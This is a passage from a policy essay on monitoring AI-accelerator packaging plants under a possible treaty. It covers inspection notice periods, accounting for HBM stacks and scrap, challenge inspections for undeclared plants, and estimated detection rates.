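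Inspectors would also need to arrive quickly. The OPCW gives at least 120 hours' notice before visiting one of these chemical plants, and its inspectors normally stay no longer than 24 hours. A line making 100,000 accelerators a year would use about 5,500 HBM stacks in 120 hours. Side by side, those stacks would cover about two-thirds of a square metre. The owner could easily remove them before inspectors arrived, but it would be harder to delete every machine log and test record of them.

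Counting components may work better than looking for suspicious machines, because a hidden line needs many dies and memory stacks but relatively little machine time. An inspector could check whether every die and stack that entered a plant had left in a declared accelerator, was still in stock, or had been scrapped.

The obvious way for a plant to cheat is to overstate its scrap. Suppose it starts a million accelerators a year and loses 2 percent during chip attachment but reports 5 percent. It could then divert 30,000 working accelerators and record them as failures. To prevent this, the monitor could require the plant to keep its scrap until inspectors had counted it. At four HBM stacks per accelerator, the scrap would be 120,000 stacks short. But this check works only for components the monitor knows about. If the owner brought in unrecorded stacks from an old stockpile, the plant's declared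 figures would still balance.

### Finding an undeclared plant

Random inspections of listed plants can't find an unlisted one. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this with challenge inspections, which let any member government ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member country, declared or not, with as little as 12 hours' notice. No government requested one in the convention's first 25 years, partly because a request amounts to a public accusation and would be embarrassing if inspectors found nothing.

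An AI treaty could include the same right, but someone would first have to know which building to suspect. In satellite images, a packaging line of about 20 machines would look like other light industry. Evidence would more likely come from a whistleblower, an unusual order for polymer, or the disappearance of engineers who had worked with HBM.

The US rule suggests another way to cut off a hidden plant's supplies without finding it. Because factories must presume that an advanced die is restricted, they can't rely on the attestation of a packager that isn't on the approved list. A treaty could also bar factories and memory makers from delivering AI components to any packaging plant that inspectors hadn't registered. A hidden plant would then need a registered front company, a dishonest supplier, or components from before the treaty.

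### Few capable firms, or too many possible plants

Supporters of packaging inspections can point out that many companies own the tools but few have put HBM on organic interposers, so a few teams of inspectors could cover those that have. Inspectors at a packaging plant can also count complete accelerators instead of inferring the number from shipments of parts.

Monitoring packaging is especially important if the processor dies and HBM are already stockpiled. Huawei would need about 3.2 million dies, two for each Ascend 910C, to use all the HBM that AI Frontiers estimates Chinese firms have stockpiled. Moolenaar's letter says Huawei obtained "millions" of dies through Sophgo. Many of these parts are probably in finished accelerators by now. For any that aren't, packaging is the last major manufacturing step a monitor could still detect.

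However, more companies are becoming capable of this packaging, so a list of them could be out of date within a year or two. Frequent inspections would also expose the business secrets of companies that have nothing to do with AI, which could make governments less willing to accept inspections.

Processors and HBM are easier to monitor because far fewer factories make them, which is also why BIS asked the chip factories for quarterly reports.

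The value of packaging inspections depends on whether a hidden project still needs to get dies and memory. Suppose checks at chip factories and memory makers would catch 90 percent of projects that need new components, and packaging inspections would independently catch 40 percent. Together they would catch 94 percent, only four percentage points more than the first checks alone. If a project already had all its dies and memory, those checks would catch nothing, and the monitor would have to rely on packaging inspections, with their 40 percent detection rate, and on finding the accelerators once they were in use.
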